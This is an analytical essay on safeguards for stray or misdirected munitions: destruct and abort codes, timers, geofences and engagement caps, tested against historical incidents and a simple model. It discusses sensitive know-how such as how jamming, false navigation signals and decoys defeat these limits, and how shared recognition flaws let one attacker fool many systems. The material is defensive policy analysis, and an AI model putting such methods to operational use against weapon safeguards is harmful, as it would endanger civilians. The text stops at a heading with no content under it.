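He proposed a system that would detect the launch, alert a control centre, let an authorised person decide, send a destruct code by satellite and inform the country in the missile's path. The equipment was ordinary, and he calculated that a satellite in high orbit would need a transmitter of no more than 12 watts to reach the warheads.

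Disarming the warhead would have been the cheapest method, but Frankel rejected relying on it alone because the country under threat would still see a missile coming and might fire back. That country needed proof that the warhead was gone. Cruise missiles were easier, because a command could send them to empty ocean and make them climb to where the other side could see them.

Frankel also saw an advantage for leaders who planned to launch on warning, before enemy warheads had landed. They would gain about 20 minutes to find out whether the warning was real. But a president who believed he could take back a launch might order one more readily. Frankel considered this unrealistic given the previous 40 years, but that record is weak evidence because presidents had no way to take a launch back during that time. A drone operator who can abort a dive faces the same temptation, on a much smaller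 scale, to begin one just to get a better look.

### Could an enemy steal or forge the command?

Frankel answered SAC's objection with codes. Each missile would hold a secret random number and destroy itself only on receiving the same number. An enemy who intercepted one number would learn nothing about the next. The missile would also accept only a limited number of attempts. A number of 32 binary digits has about 4.3 billion possible values, so with 100 attempts an enemy's chance of guessing correctly would be about one in 43 million.

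Theft of the codes was a greater worry than guessing. Frankel suggested changing the codes regularly, storing them at separate sites and splitting each code so that no site held all of it. He conceded that nothing could eliminate the risk of espionage, and that a president would want to hear that there was no risk.

Frankel's last safeguard was a "disable code". Once leaders had made an irreversible decision to attack, they could send it to make the missiles ignore any destruct command, real or stolen. This is a good answer to the fear that an enemy could disarm the country in the middle of a nuclear war, but leaders who use the code can no longer stop the attack. The code is also another secret to protect. A rogue officer who had it could make an unauthorised launch unstoppable, so Frankel wanted to keep these codes high in the chain of command.

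Codes do not resolve every objection to destruct systems. Retired submarine commanders told Frankel that they disliked these systems mainly because they added complexity and unreliability. A faulty receiver or explosive charge could ruin a missile without enemy interference.

### Which arguments hold for cheap munitions

SAC's fear of a forged command applies much less to drones, because a forged abort wastes one inexpensive munition, whereas the forgery SAC feared could have destroyed the country's deterrent. An enemy is also unlikely to guess an abort code, even against a large fleet. If a million drones each had their own 32-bit code and allowed 100 attempts, an enemy who used every attempt would have about a 2% chance of guessing even one code, and longer codes would make that chance negligible.

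Cost is not a serious obstacle to authenticating abort orders either. The VGI-9 already requires a PIN before each mission, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting functions. The PIN works much like a permissive action link. A module that can check a PIN before launch could also check an abort code in flight.

Capture is a bigger problem for drones than it was for missiles in guarded silos, because drones crash behind enemy lines every day. Russian specialists have already taken apart a damaged Bumblebee drone. If a whole fleet shared one abort code, a single wreck might reveal it, and an enemy could then stop every drone at once. If each drone had its own code, a wreck would reveal only the code of a drone that had already crashed, but someone would have to manage millions of codes. Mistakes in handling them are likely, since Ukraine had more than 500 companies making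 4.5 million small attack drones a year by 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre.

An enemy can also jam the link, which is easier than forging an order. GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war* found Russian forces far more effective at drowning out drone links with noise than at systematically deceiving them. Jamming can block a real abort order even if the munition uses authentication to reject false ones.

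Frankel could largely ignore jamming because a country with a stray missile heading towards it would want the destruct signal to get through. He also had minutes in which to send the signal, and allowed ten for repeating it. But a drone's target jams the link to survive, usually without knowing whether an abort order is on its way, and the operator may have only seconds to send one. Frankel's argument for an abort system is therefore strongest for long-range drones, which spend most of their flight away from the target's jammers.

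Positive control, which requires an order to continue the attack, carries over to drones better than remote destruction does. A drone flying 240 kilometres at 150 km/h is in the air for more than an hour and a half. Its software could require a fresh, authenticated order at the last point where reception is usually good, and turn the drone away if none arrived. The enemy could still block that order, so the user would lose some attacks. Near a village or a busy road, an army with millions of drones can often accept that loss, although the delay may harm soldiers under fire from the target. Once a drone has flown past the last point of good reception, the operator must again rely on a link that may fail.

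## What happened when munitions went astray?

Munitions have hit ships, aircraft and buildings that nobody had chosen as targets. In some cases the weapon had no limit that could have stopped it, and in others the limit acted too late or in the wrong place. Investigators have usually worked out how the launch happened, but they have published much less about self-destruction, so readers often have to infer whether the weapon had a self-destruct mechanism and whether it failed.

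### A torpedo that turned back

In the early hours of 25 October 1944, the American submarine USS Tang fired its last torpedo at a damaged Japanese ship in the Taiwan Strait. The torpedo, an electric Mark 18, should have run straight, but it broke the surface, curved left and kept turning. The captain, Richard O'Kane, called for emergency speed and tried to swing the stern clear, but the torpedo hit near the stern about 20 seconds after launch. Of the 87 men aboard, 78 died, and the Japanese captured the other nine.

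The torpedo had two limits. Its warhead armed only after a short run, so that it could not explode right beside the submarine, and its battery lasted for about 4,000 yards (3,660 metres). At 29 knots it covered roughly 300 metres in 20 seconds, far enough to arm the warhead, and it could have run for almost four more minutes. Both limits apparently worked as designed, but neither could protect the Tang. Survivors saw the torpedo turn, but the explosion destroyed the evidence of the cause, which could have been a jammed rudder or a faulty gyroscope.

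Seven months earlier, USS Tullibee had sunk north of Palau, probably in the same way. Its only survivor reported an explosion a minute or two after the submarine fired two torpedoes, and the US Navy inferred that one of them had circled back. A longer arming distance might have saved the Tang, but probably not the Tullibee, because the warhead would have had to stay unarmed for at least a minute. A torpedo running at 30 knots covers more than 900 metres in that time, so such a delay would make it useless against many targets.

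Later torpedoes have an anti-circular-run device, which compares the torpedo's heading with its heading at launch and shuts down the motor or disarms the warhead if the torpedo turns too far. Like the 1907 rule on torpedoes that miss, it relies on an event rather than a timer. The device suits torpedoes meant to run straight, but a homing torpedo has to turn to search for its target, so it needs a more complicated rule. The Tang's loss caused no dispute between states because it happened in wartime and harmed only the side that fired.

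### An exercise missile and an airliner

On 4 October 2001, Ukrainian air-defence crews in Crimea were firing at target drones over the Black Sea while Siberia Airlines Flight 1812, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk, was crossing the sea. The airliner broke up and crashed about 190 kilometres from Sochi, killing all 78 people aboard. The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates air accidents in several former Soviet states, concluded that the warhead of an S-200, a large long-range missile, had exploded just above the aircraft.

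A ground radar must illuminate an S-200's target throughout the flight, and the missile steers towards the echo. In the usual reconstruction, a different missile destroyed the drone first, and the S-200 flew on and picked up an echo from the airliner, which was in roughly the same direction but about 250 kilometres farther away.

Ukrainian officials at first denied responsibility, saying that the missile had destroyed itself over the sea and that the airliner had been outside its direction and range. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also said at first that the weapons in the exercise could not have reached the airliner's route, but the wreckage showed that the missile had reached it. It is less clear why the missile did not destroy itself. The mechanism may have failed, or it may never have been triggered, because the missile still had an echo to follow and so had not lost its target.

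Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksandr Kuzmuk, lost his post that month. Ukraine later agreed to pay $200,000 for each victim, without accepting legal liability.

A timer set for the exercise would probably have prevented the disaster. The crew knew roughly when the missile should reach the drone, and even at 2.5 kilometres a second it needed another 100 seconds to fly the extra 250 kilometres. Switching off the radar would have aborted the attack, but only if someone had noticed that the missile was following the wrong echo. The organisers could also have cleared the airspace out to the missile's full range, which would have protected the airliner even if every device on the missile failed.

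### Two missiles launched during checks

Taiwan and India have each launched a missile by accident. On 1 July 2016, the crew of the Taiwanese patrol ship Chin Chiang was simulating a launch at Zuoying Naval Base. Investigators found that a petty officer, working without his supervisor, had left the system in combat mode. The ship fired a real Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile, which flew about 75 kilometres towards China in two minutes. It then went through a Taiwanese fishing boat without exploding, killing the captain and injuring three others.

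Nobody had chosen the boat as a target, so the missile's radar seeker presumably found it. The warhead did not explode, but that may be because a fishing boat is too flimsy to trigger a fuze meant for warships, not because a safety device worked. It is unclear whether the missile had a self-destruct function. China demanded an explanation, Taiwan said the launch was an accident, and prosecutors charged members of the crew.

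An abort order would have been of little use, because someone would have had to realise within two minutes that a simulation had become a real launch, and the missile may have had no means of receiving the order. A time limit would not have helped either, because an anti-ship missile has to be able to fly for two minutes. The safeguard that mattered was the separation between training and combat modes, which one person could defeat by leaving a setting unchanged.

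On 9 March 2022, the Indian Air Force accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan, a nuclear-armed neighbour. Pakistani air defences detected the missile over India at 6:43 pm. It then turned towards Pakistan, crossed the border and fell near the town of Mian Channu at about 6:50, damaging property but killing nobody. Pakistan's military described it as unarmed.

India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. In August 2022, after an official inquiry, it dismissed three officers for departing from standard procedures. Human error is therefore better supported than a malfunction as the explanation, although India did not publish the full inquiry. Pakistan condemned the launch, asked for a joint investigation and complained that India had not warned it immediately. It also asked whether the missile had a self-destruct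 mechanism and, if so, why it had not worked. India has not publicly resolved this question, and the crash alone does not show whether the missile lacked such a mechanism or had one that was switched off or broken.

The BrahMos spent about three minutes over India after Pakistan detected it. A destruct order in that time would have kept it out of Pakistan, provided India's crew was tracking it and had the authority to destroy it without asking a superior. Frankel designed his system for nuclear missiles with a similar case in mind. His plan also included telling the threatened country at once, which India could have done without any new equipment on the missile. A lock that physically disconnected the missile during maintenance would have been better, since it would have prevented the launch.

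### The air-defence missile in Przewodów

On 15 November 2022, while Russia was firing a large number of missiles at Ukraine, an explosion killed two men at a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village a few kilometres from the Ukrainian border. The Associated Press, citing an American intelligence official, first reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland, but withdrew the report the next day.

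By then Poland and NATO had concluded that the explosion probably came from a Ukrainian air-defence missile that had missed its target. Polish experts later identified it as an S-300 5V55 missile. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, at first insisted that the missile was not Ukrainian, then said he could not be completely certain. Poland raised the readiness of some of its forces and consulted its allies, but it did not retaliate. NATO's secretary general said that Ukraine was not to blame, because Russia's attack had forced it to fire.

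Missiles of this family are supposed to destroy themselves if they miss, so observers have generally inferred that the self-destruct mechanism failed. That is plausible, but no published examination of the wreckage has confirmed it. The mechanism might also have worked too late, or damage from another explosion might have disabled it.

If the missile failed to self-destruct, preventing the strike on Przewodów required a more reliable self-destruct mechanism, and a new rule would not have helped. A range too short to reach the border would have left the towns along it unprotected. If Ukraine had forbidden its crews to fire towards Poland, they could not have intercepted Russian missiles approaching from that side.

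### Drones over the Baltic states and Finland

Attack drones have since strayed into neighbouring countries much more often. In August 2025 a Ukrainian drone exploded in Estonia, about 50 miles from the Russian border, and a farmer found the crater in a field. TWZ's *Stray Drone Striking Estonia Highlights Dangers Of Rapidly Expanding Long-Range War* reports that Estonian officials blamed Russian jamming but had only preliminary data.

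Many more drones went astray in 2026, as Ukraine attacked Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland. On 23 March a drone crashed in Lithuania. Two days later there were crashes in Latvia and in Estonia, where a drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant. Nobody was hurt, and the plant kept working. *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW, suggests that the drones in Latvia and Estonia may have been heading for the port of Ust-Luga.

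The ownership of these drones is well established. *A drone that crashed in Latvia has been identified* (2026) reports that Latvia's forces identified that drone from its debris. Why the drones went off course is less certain. Estonia's prosecutor general, quoted in Valga Municipality's *A lost drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant*, said that the drone did not appear to be aimed at Estonia. According to ERR News' *EDF commander*, Andrus Merilo, the commander of the Estonian Defence Forces, thought Russian electronic warfare had probably diverted some of the drones, and pointed to interference with satellite navigation in the area.

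His predecessor, Martin Herem, offered several other explanations in ERR News' *Former EDF chief*. Russian air defences might have damaged the drone. Its image recognition might have been searching for a chimney in Russia and matched one in Estonia after the drone left its route. Or Russia might have captured Ukrainian drones and sent one across the border. Herem was speculating, but his second explanation shows how target recognition could make a navigation error worse. A stray drone that searches for chimneys may hit another power plant, while one that follows coordinates will probably hit something at random.

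Herem, by then defence minister, gave a fuller count in December. Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days, and six had fallen on Estonian territory, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). He listed route-setting mistakes and Russian electronic and kinetic air defences as possible causes. Ukraine denied choosing routes through Estonia, and the surviving drone parts contained no evidence to the contrary. Herem also said Ukraine had sent thousands of drones against targets near Estonia in that period. If the number was 4,000, about 1% of them crossed the border.

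One drone's flight over Lithuania and Latvia into southern Estonia on 11 November still has no confirmed explanation. At least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace that night, NATO scrambled jets, and all three governments told people to take shelter, according to *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026).

A time limit would have given the Auvere plant little protection, because the plant is only about 45 kilometres from Ust-Luga. A drone that flies 900 kilometres at 150 km/h needs six hours. Adding just 5% to its timer for headwinds gives it another 18 minutes, enough to fly 45 kilometres. A geographic boundary could have been much tighter, but it works only if the drone calculates its position correctly. If a false navigation signal shifts the drone's calculated position 50 kilometres east, the drone can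 cross into Estonia while its software still places it in Russia.

There is little evidence about self-destruction on these drones. One that crashed near Kouvola in Finland on 29 March was carrying an unexploded warhead, which the authorities later detonated (Reuters, *Ukrainian stray drone that fell in Finland carried a warhead, police say*, 2026). Investigators then identified the drones that came down in Finland that month as Chaika decoys, which are meant to make Russia waste its missiles, and found only a few kilograms of explosive (Militarnyi, *Finland Identifies Downed Ukrainian Drones in March as Chaika Decoy Drones*, 2026). The unexploded warhead does not prove that a self-destruct mechanism failed, because the Kouvola drone may never have had one.

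### The oil depot that cost a government

The political damage was greatest in Latvia. On 7 May 2026, three drones flew in from Russia. One left again, and two crashed. Firefighters quickly put out a fire at an oil depot in Rēzekne, about 40 kilometres from the border, and found four empty tanks damaged. *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (Latvian Ministry of Defence, 2026) says responders found debris from one drone at the depot and were still looking for the other. *How the Ukrainian drone incident brought down Latvia's government* (European Pravda, 2026) reports that both hit the depot.

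NATO jets patrolled the border for hours but did not shoot. Their rules required pilots to identify a target by eye and to be certain that shooting it down would not endanger civilians. Latvia blamed Russia for the incident before confirming whose drones they were. Kyiv then acknowledged that they were Ukrainian, apologised and offered help. The defence minister resigned, and within a week so did the prime minister, Evika Siliņa. The drones set off the crisis, though the coalition may have had other reasons to collapse.

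A senior Ukrainian official went further and said that Russia had deliberately diverted the drones from their targets. C4ISRNET's *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (2026) called this the strongest public confirmation so far that Moscow uses the tactic. But Ukraine owned the drones and has an obvious interest in blaming Russia. Russian jamming around a port would scatter some drones across the border even if Russia did not intend to send them there. Recordings of false navigation signals that consistently pushed drones towards Latvia would be much better evidence of intent.

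An abort order probably could not have saved the depot. These drones fly hundreds of kilometres behind the front, and the interference that corrupts their navigation may also block the operator's signal. A drone could instead compare position estimates from several sources, such as satellite signals, its own motion sensors and a camera image of the ground, and abort the attack if they disagree. It would still have to come down somewhere, without a reliable estimate of its position.

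Russian drones also cross into NATO countries. In September 2025 about 20 entered Poland, where allied jets shot down four, and on 29 May 2026 one hit an apartment building in the Romanian city of Galați, injuring two people. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back* (2026) reports that Western officials suspect some of these incursions were deliberate, while others probably resulted from errors or damage by Ukrainian defences. Romania has since become more willing to shoot, and one of its F-16s downed a Shahed-type drone on 24 July.

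A state cannot rely on shooting down stray munitions that its neighbours' limits fail to stop, because radar can miss them. Estonia's radars detect objects flying below 100 metres only intermittently, according to Daily Baltic. Bulgaria's prime minister told DW that neither Bulgarian nor other NATO radars had detected a Ukrainian drone that crashed in Bulgaria in August 2026.

### Sea drones that exploded on schedule

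In Romania, the self-destruct function worked but nearly caused a disaster. On the afternoon of 4 June 2026, near Sevastopol in Crimea, Ukraine lost contact with four Sargan-3000s, uncrewed boats packed with explosives that were heading for the eastern Black Sea. Early the next morning, one turned up about 250 kilometres to the west, beside Berth 78 in Constanța, Romania's largest port. It exploded at 10:27, and the other three blew up at sea. This account comes from Romania's defence ministry, which published Ukraine's answers to its questions in July (statement carried by Agerpres, *MApN*, 2026).

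Nobody was hurt, but the explosion was about 500 metres from an oil terminal. Maritime Professional reported that Romania evacuated the port and moved more than 1,000 people off beaches. Specialists had been examining the boat that morning. The ministry said Ukraine warned Romania at 09:54 that the boats would destroy themselves, which left 33 minutes to clear Berth 78.

Other accounts differ on the details. Ernst's *Explosion of Ukrainian naval drone in Romania’s Constanța port triggers fresh tensions* (2026) reported that Romania's government first said Ukraine had confirmed the loss of four boats at around 06:20, after Romanian officials got in touch. It also identified the boat as a Sea Baby, a different model. Militarnyi's *Surface Drone Explodes in Romania’s Port of Constanța* (2026) relayed two explanations for the blast, a collision with a barrier and a preset timer. The timer is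 now much more likely, because Ukraine gave Romania a scheduled period for the explosions and all four boats blew up within a few hours of each other.

Ukraine said Russian electronic warfare was the most likely cause of the loss of contact. Russia's embassy in Romania denied any involvement. The boat covered 250 kilometres in 12 to 18 hours, an average of at least 14 km/h. Black Sea currents are much slower than that, so although officials said the boat had drifted, its engine was probably running for much of the way. If so, its lost-link behaviour mattered at least as much as its timer, because a boat that stopped its engine when it lost contact would still have been far out at sea when it exploded.

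Without the link, Ukraine also had no way to cancel the timer, even though it knew when the boats would explode and one of them had reached a civilian port. A timer of less than three hours from the loss of contact would have destroyed a boat before it could reach the coast, because a boat that can do 80 km/h needs just over three hours to travel 250 kilometres. But with that timer Ukraine would also lose boats whose link came back after four hours.

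Romania's defence minister, Radu Miruță, suggested instead that lost boats destroy themselves 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from the Romanian coast, where the country's territorial waters begin, according to Militarnyi's *Romania Calls for Ukrainian Naval Drones to Self-Destruct Near Its Waters* (2026). This boundary would protect the port without shortening missions elsewhere, but jamming or false signals could defeat it, as they can on an aerial drone. It could also cause a boat to blow up next to a passing ship; crews of commercial vessels saw two of the explosions on 5 June.

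The two limits work better together. The boundary would stop most lost boats, and a timer would stop those that had also lost their position. Romania also asked Ukraine to open a permanent channel between the two navies, and its defence ministry says procedures for timely warnings are now in place. Faster warnings may well be the most useful change. Ukraine had lost contact the previous afternoon, and a warning that evening would have given Romania the whole night to search.

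### Which limits could have stopped the weapons

The table gives a judgement for each case, assuming that the limit itself worked.

| Case | Shorter timer | Limit on range, area or direction | Abort or destruct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Tang, 1944 | No, it hit after 20 seconds | Yes, a limit on turning | No, there was no link and too little time |
| Flight 1812, 2001 | Yes, if set for the drone's distance | Yes, if the range was right for the exercise | Yes, if the crew noticed the wrong echo |
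| Hsiung Feng III, 2016 | No, the flight was short | Only if set before the accidental launch | Unlikely in two minutes |
| BrahMos, 2022 | Unlikely | Yes, a boundary short of Pakistan | Possibly, over India |
| Przewodów, 2022 | Yes, if it still left time to reach real targets | Yes, but it would weaken air defence near the border | Possibly, if the crew saw the miss |
| Auvere and Rēzekne, 2026 | Unlikely | Yes, with a correct position | Unlikely under jamming |
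| Constanța, 2026 | Yes | Yes, with a correct position | No, contact was lost |

Timers help most when a weapon can stay in the air or at sea for much longer than its task requires. The S-200 flew on for well over a minute after its target had gone, and the boats off Romania were active for most of a day. Timers help less in cases like the drone at Auvere, which was close to its likely target, or a cruise missile flying the wrong way, which needs no more time than one on course.

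Limits on area or direction would have helped in more of these cases, but they depend on the weapon measuring its position accurately. A torpedo's gyroscope works without outside signals, whereas a long-range drone usually needs satellite navigation to correct its course. Russian interference can therefore both push the drone off course and disable the area limit meant to stop it, just as one defect in a mine can disable both the timer and its backup.

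Abort orders look like the weakest safeguard in these cases. The Tang's crew saw the danger at once but could not command the torpedo. Ukraine could not contact its boats, and Taiwan had only two minutes to act. Only India, and perhaps the air-defence crews, had both enough time and a weapon that might have been within command range. For the launches in Taiwan and India, a lock on the launcher would have been simpler and more reliable than any safeguard on the missile.

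These cases cannot show how often limits fail. A missile that misses and destroys itself over an empty field rarely makes the news, so the well-known accidents are mostly those where a limit was missing or did not work. The sample of M85 strike sites in Lebanon had a similar bias.

The cases are also weak evidence about deliberate provocation. Most were accidents, and even where Russian interference sent a drone astray, no one has established that anyone chose where it hit. A timer that halves the hours in which a weapon is live would roughly halve the chance of a random accident, but it would do much less against someone who wants to trigger an attack and can wait until the weapon is live. The restraint that states showed is also hard to generalize to a provocation, because Poland and the Baltic states were dealing with a friendly country's weapons and India admitted its mistake within two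 days. A provoker would try to make the attack look intentional, and would have good reason to choose a target where it would kill more people than a strike on an empty oil tank.

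## How much damage can a time-limited or abortable attack still do?

The torpedoes, missiles and drones that went astray mostly did so one at a time. If an army launches twenty munitions with the same software, all twenty could make the same mistake before anyone stops them. Scharre calls the damage a weapon could do before a person can intervene its *damage potential*.

The damage depends on how destructive each attack is, how long correction takes, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. For a fleet, Scharre adds up the damage potential of every weapon of that type operating at the same time, because they may all share a flaw.

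Scharre compared four weapons that could all use the same radar seeker. The HARM, an American anti-radar missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, so a faulty seeker has little time or space to find a wrong target. The Harpy, which he credited with over two and a half hours of endurance, can search a much wider area but can still hit only one target. The third was a hypothetical drone that carries several missiles and needs a person to approve each target. If the first attack goes wrong, that person can refuse the next one. The fourth was the same drone without the approval step, which could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

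Crews can stop launching HARMs or Harpys once they notice a problem. They may be unable to recall the Harpys already in the air.

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, shows how people can limit a weapon's damage without preventing its first mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado after an operator accepted the system's wrong identification. Crews then kept their Patriots on standby. A little over a week later, an operator brought a battery to "ready" in response to a false missile track, apparently without realising that it was in automatic mode, and the battery shot down an American F/A-18. Scharre argues that a Patriot nobody could halt might have destroyed far more friendly aircraft.

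Those two aircraft made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements, but a tiny share of its opportunities for error. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties around 60 batteries, which produced millions of possible encounters. At one mistake per 10,000 encounters, a million encounters would lead to 100 mistakes.

### Objections to Scharre's argument

People make mistakes too, as the Tornado case shows. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges criticisms that rest on the weapons not being human. Scharre accepts that software may make fewer errors than people, but he worries more about how many errors happen together, because thousands of people are very unlikely to make precisely the same mistake at once. His argument is good, but people with the same training also share habits. The US Army's own investigation criticised Patriot crews for "trusting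 the system without question".

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood objects to judging a weapon's reliability without considering the people who use it. For example, a commander who knows that a munition confuses tractors with tanks can keep it away from farmland. That makes mistakes less likely, but it does not reduce the damage if the commander is wrong about what is in the area.

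Careful organisations can also make dangerous equipment much safer. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and by 2003 it had lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarines. Scharre doubts that many countries' armed forces could match this record with autonomous weapons. *Machine Failing* (2024) looks for the causes of military accidents earlier, in how armed forces buy and develop software. If the main problem lies there, even a very careful crew may receive a weapon that already has a serious flaw.

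Autonomy can also save lives. More than 30 countries have air defences with automatic modes, because rockets and missiles can arrive faster than people can approve shots at them. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* recommends that debates about the risks also consider how autonomy could improve the conduct of war. Damage potential leaves out these benefits, so it can help compare the dangers of two weapons but is not enough to decide whether an army should use either.

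### A model with twenty munitions

A simple model shows how the limits compare. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not describe a real weapon. Suppose an army launches *N* munitions that can each attack once. Each makes wrongful attacks at a rate *r* and searches for a time *T*. The chance that one munition gets through its search without a wrongful attack is e^(−rT), so the expected number of wrongful attacks is:

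N(1 − e^(−rT))

*Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* (Jacques, 2002) uses the same kind of formula for the area a munition searches, and assumes that lookalikes, the objects it might mistake for targets, are scattered at random. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) expresses the formula in terms of time. There, *r* is the density of lookalikes multiplied by the munition's speed, the width of the strip it scans and the chance that it mistakes a lookalike for a target.

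For instance, a munition that scans a strip 500 metres wide at 100 km/h covers 50 square kilometres an hour. If there is one lookalike per 10 square kilometres, it passes five an hour. If it wrongly attacks 1% of them, *r* is 0.05 per hour. Twenty such munitions would make about one wrongful attack in an hour and about seven in nine hours. The model does not account for munitions that would hit a real target first and so have no chance to hit a wrong one.

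Suppose a provoker sets out decoys that raise *r* to 6 per hour. A munition that ignores 99% of ordinary lookalikes may still attack a good imitation almost every time, so six convincing decoys in the 50 square kilometres would be enough. If each hit destroyed a decoy, the provoker would need at least 20 to use up the whole group. The model assumes that the provoker replaces lost decoys or has enough of them.

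| Limit on 20 munitions | Wrongful attacks from random errors (*r* = 0.05) | Wrongful attacks under provocation (*r* = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine hours | 7.2 | 20.0 |
| One hour | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| Ten minutes | 0.2 | 12.6 |
| One hour, with an abort after five minutes that reaches 80% | – | 10.3 |
| One hour, with a cap of two attacks for the group | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Almost eight munitions have already attacked when the abort order arrives, so even an order that reached every remaining munition would leave about eight wrongful attacks. The order fails to reach two or three others, and nearly all of those attack before the hour is over. With random errors, the crew would usually have no reason to abort at five minutes, because there is only an 8% chance that anything has gone wrong by then.

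An attentive crew can abort very late. Over Kosovo in 1999, an American weapons officer was steering a missile towards a supposed radar when he saw the outline of a church in the picture. According to an account that Scharre quotes, he turned the missile into an empty field with three seconds left. But he was guiding one missile, whereas the crew in the model has to recognise a provocation while the first of 20 munitions are already diving.

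### Why a time limit suits one problem and a cap another

When wrongful attacks are rare, their expected number is roughly *N* × *r* × *T*, so a shorter timer helps against random accidents. Under provocation, most munitions attack long before the hour is up, so halving the search to 30 minutes only reduces the expected number of wrongful attacks from almost 20 to 19. To reduce it to two with a time limit alone, the army would have to end the search after about 63 seconds, which is too short to find much.

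A cap of two engagements rarely matters in a one-hour search with random errors, because the munitions usually make no more than one wrongful attack. But under provocation it prevents 18 of 20 attacks. It would also help against random errors on a nine-hour flight, reducing the expected number of wrongful attacks from seven to two.

A cap also does not depend on a good estimate of *r*. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that autonomous weapons may fail in ways nobody anticipated. People can be badly wrong about rare failures even with equipment they know well. After the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 among engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the true *r* in the model were ten times the estimate, a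 one-hour search without a cap would produce about eight wrongful attacks instead of one, while a cap of two would still allow only two.

A cap also limits correct attacks, because the munitions cannot tell which of their attacks are wrong. A group sent to destroy 12 radars would need five more approvals after its first two attacks. An enemy could also use up the cap with two cheap decoys and jam the link so that no approval arrives. The other 18 munitions would then circle until they ran out of power. An army that expects this may well set a high cap or none, even though a low cap helps most in cases of provocation.

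Stock exchanges accept a similar trade-off. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% in minutes, American regulators introduced circuit breakers that pause trading when prices fall too quickly. On one day in August 2015, they paused trading more than 1,000 times. Scharre compares a person who approves each attack to a circuit breaker, but points out that in war no outside regulator can call a halt.

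### Counting attacks across a group

A shared cap holds only if the munitions register one another's attacks quickly. In the model, the first attack under provocation begins after 30 seconds on average, and the second begins about half a minute later. If a dive takes 22.5 seconds and the munitions count an attack only when the warhead explodes, the cap will let through an extra 0.7 attacks on average. They should count an attack when the dive starts.

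Many swarms have no central controller to count attacks. In the distributed swarms that *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) describes, each drone exchanges its position and speed with the others and then works out its own commands. Munitions in such a swarm could add attack counts to those messages. If jamming split the 20 munitions into four groups that each kept its own count, a cap of two would allow eight attacks. If it isolated every munition, all 20 could attack unless the software forbade attacks without contact.

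A simpler method needs no link between the munitions. Before launch, the crew could authorize two particular munitions to attack and restrict the other 18 to searching until a person approves more. The army would lose some opportunities, because the two authorized munitions might be far from a real target when it appears, but jamming could not raise the cap.

The rule also has to define what counts as one attack. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg report, describes a demonstration in Maryland by the drone software company Auterion. The operator marked five spots on a tank and pressed one button. Five drones then flew the last 200 metres on their own and hit the tank with chalk charges. If each decision counts as one attack, two attacks could involve ten warheads, so a cap meant to limit damage should be set in warheads.

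### When munitions make the same mistake

The model treats the munitions' mistakes as independent. If they are not, the average number of wrongful attacks may stay the same while the worst case becomes much more likely. Suppose each of 20 munitions has a 5% chance of a wrongful attack, for an average of one per mission. With independent errors, five or more wrongful attacks happen in only about one mission in 400. If a single shared flaw causes them all, one mission in 20 produces 20 wrongful attacks and the rest produce none.

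Jacques worked through a milder example with three types of lookalike, which a munition mistakes for a target 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, with an average of 10% across his mix. Once one munition has attacked a lookalike, that object is more likely to be of the most deceptive type, so the chance that a second munition attacks it rises to 14.5%.

This weakens an obvious safeguard, requiring a second munition to confirm each target. In one case with frequent false alarms, Jacques found that confirmation raised the expected chance of destroying the target from 14% to 38%. In another, with few false alarms and a more lethal warhead, it lowered that chance from 72% to 70%, because the second munition sometimes rejected a real target. These calculations assumed that the two munitions judged targets independently. A good decoy would probably fool both, so confirmation would add little protection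 against a provoker.

Installing different recognition software in each munition may not solve the problem either. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured how many distinct deceptive inputs an attacker needs to fool most of a group of AI models. In one experiment, they further trained 20 varied models that recognise handwritten digits on examples labelled by the same "teacher" model. The attacker then needed substantially fewer inputs to fool 85% of the group, although each model on its own was not noticeably easier to fool. Testing munitions one by one could miss such a shared weakness. However, the attacker in the experiment had full access to the models, which an enemy might get only by capturing munitions, and digits are much simpler than battlefield images.

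Studies of language models have had similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among larger models and among models from the same company. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested AI agents in simulated financial markets and found that two strong models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak ones from the same company.

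Voting among systems also helps less when they tend to make the same errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which a majority vote among five AI-written programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. These figures may not hold for target recognition, but an army that buys seekers from three suppliers cannot assume that the seekers' errors will be independent.

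### When the error rate changes during a flight

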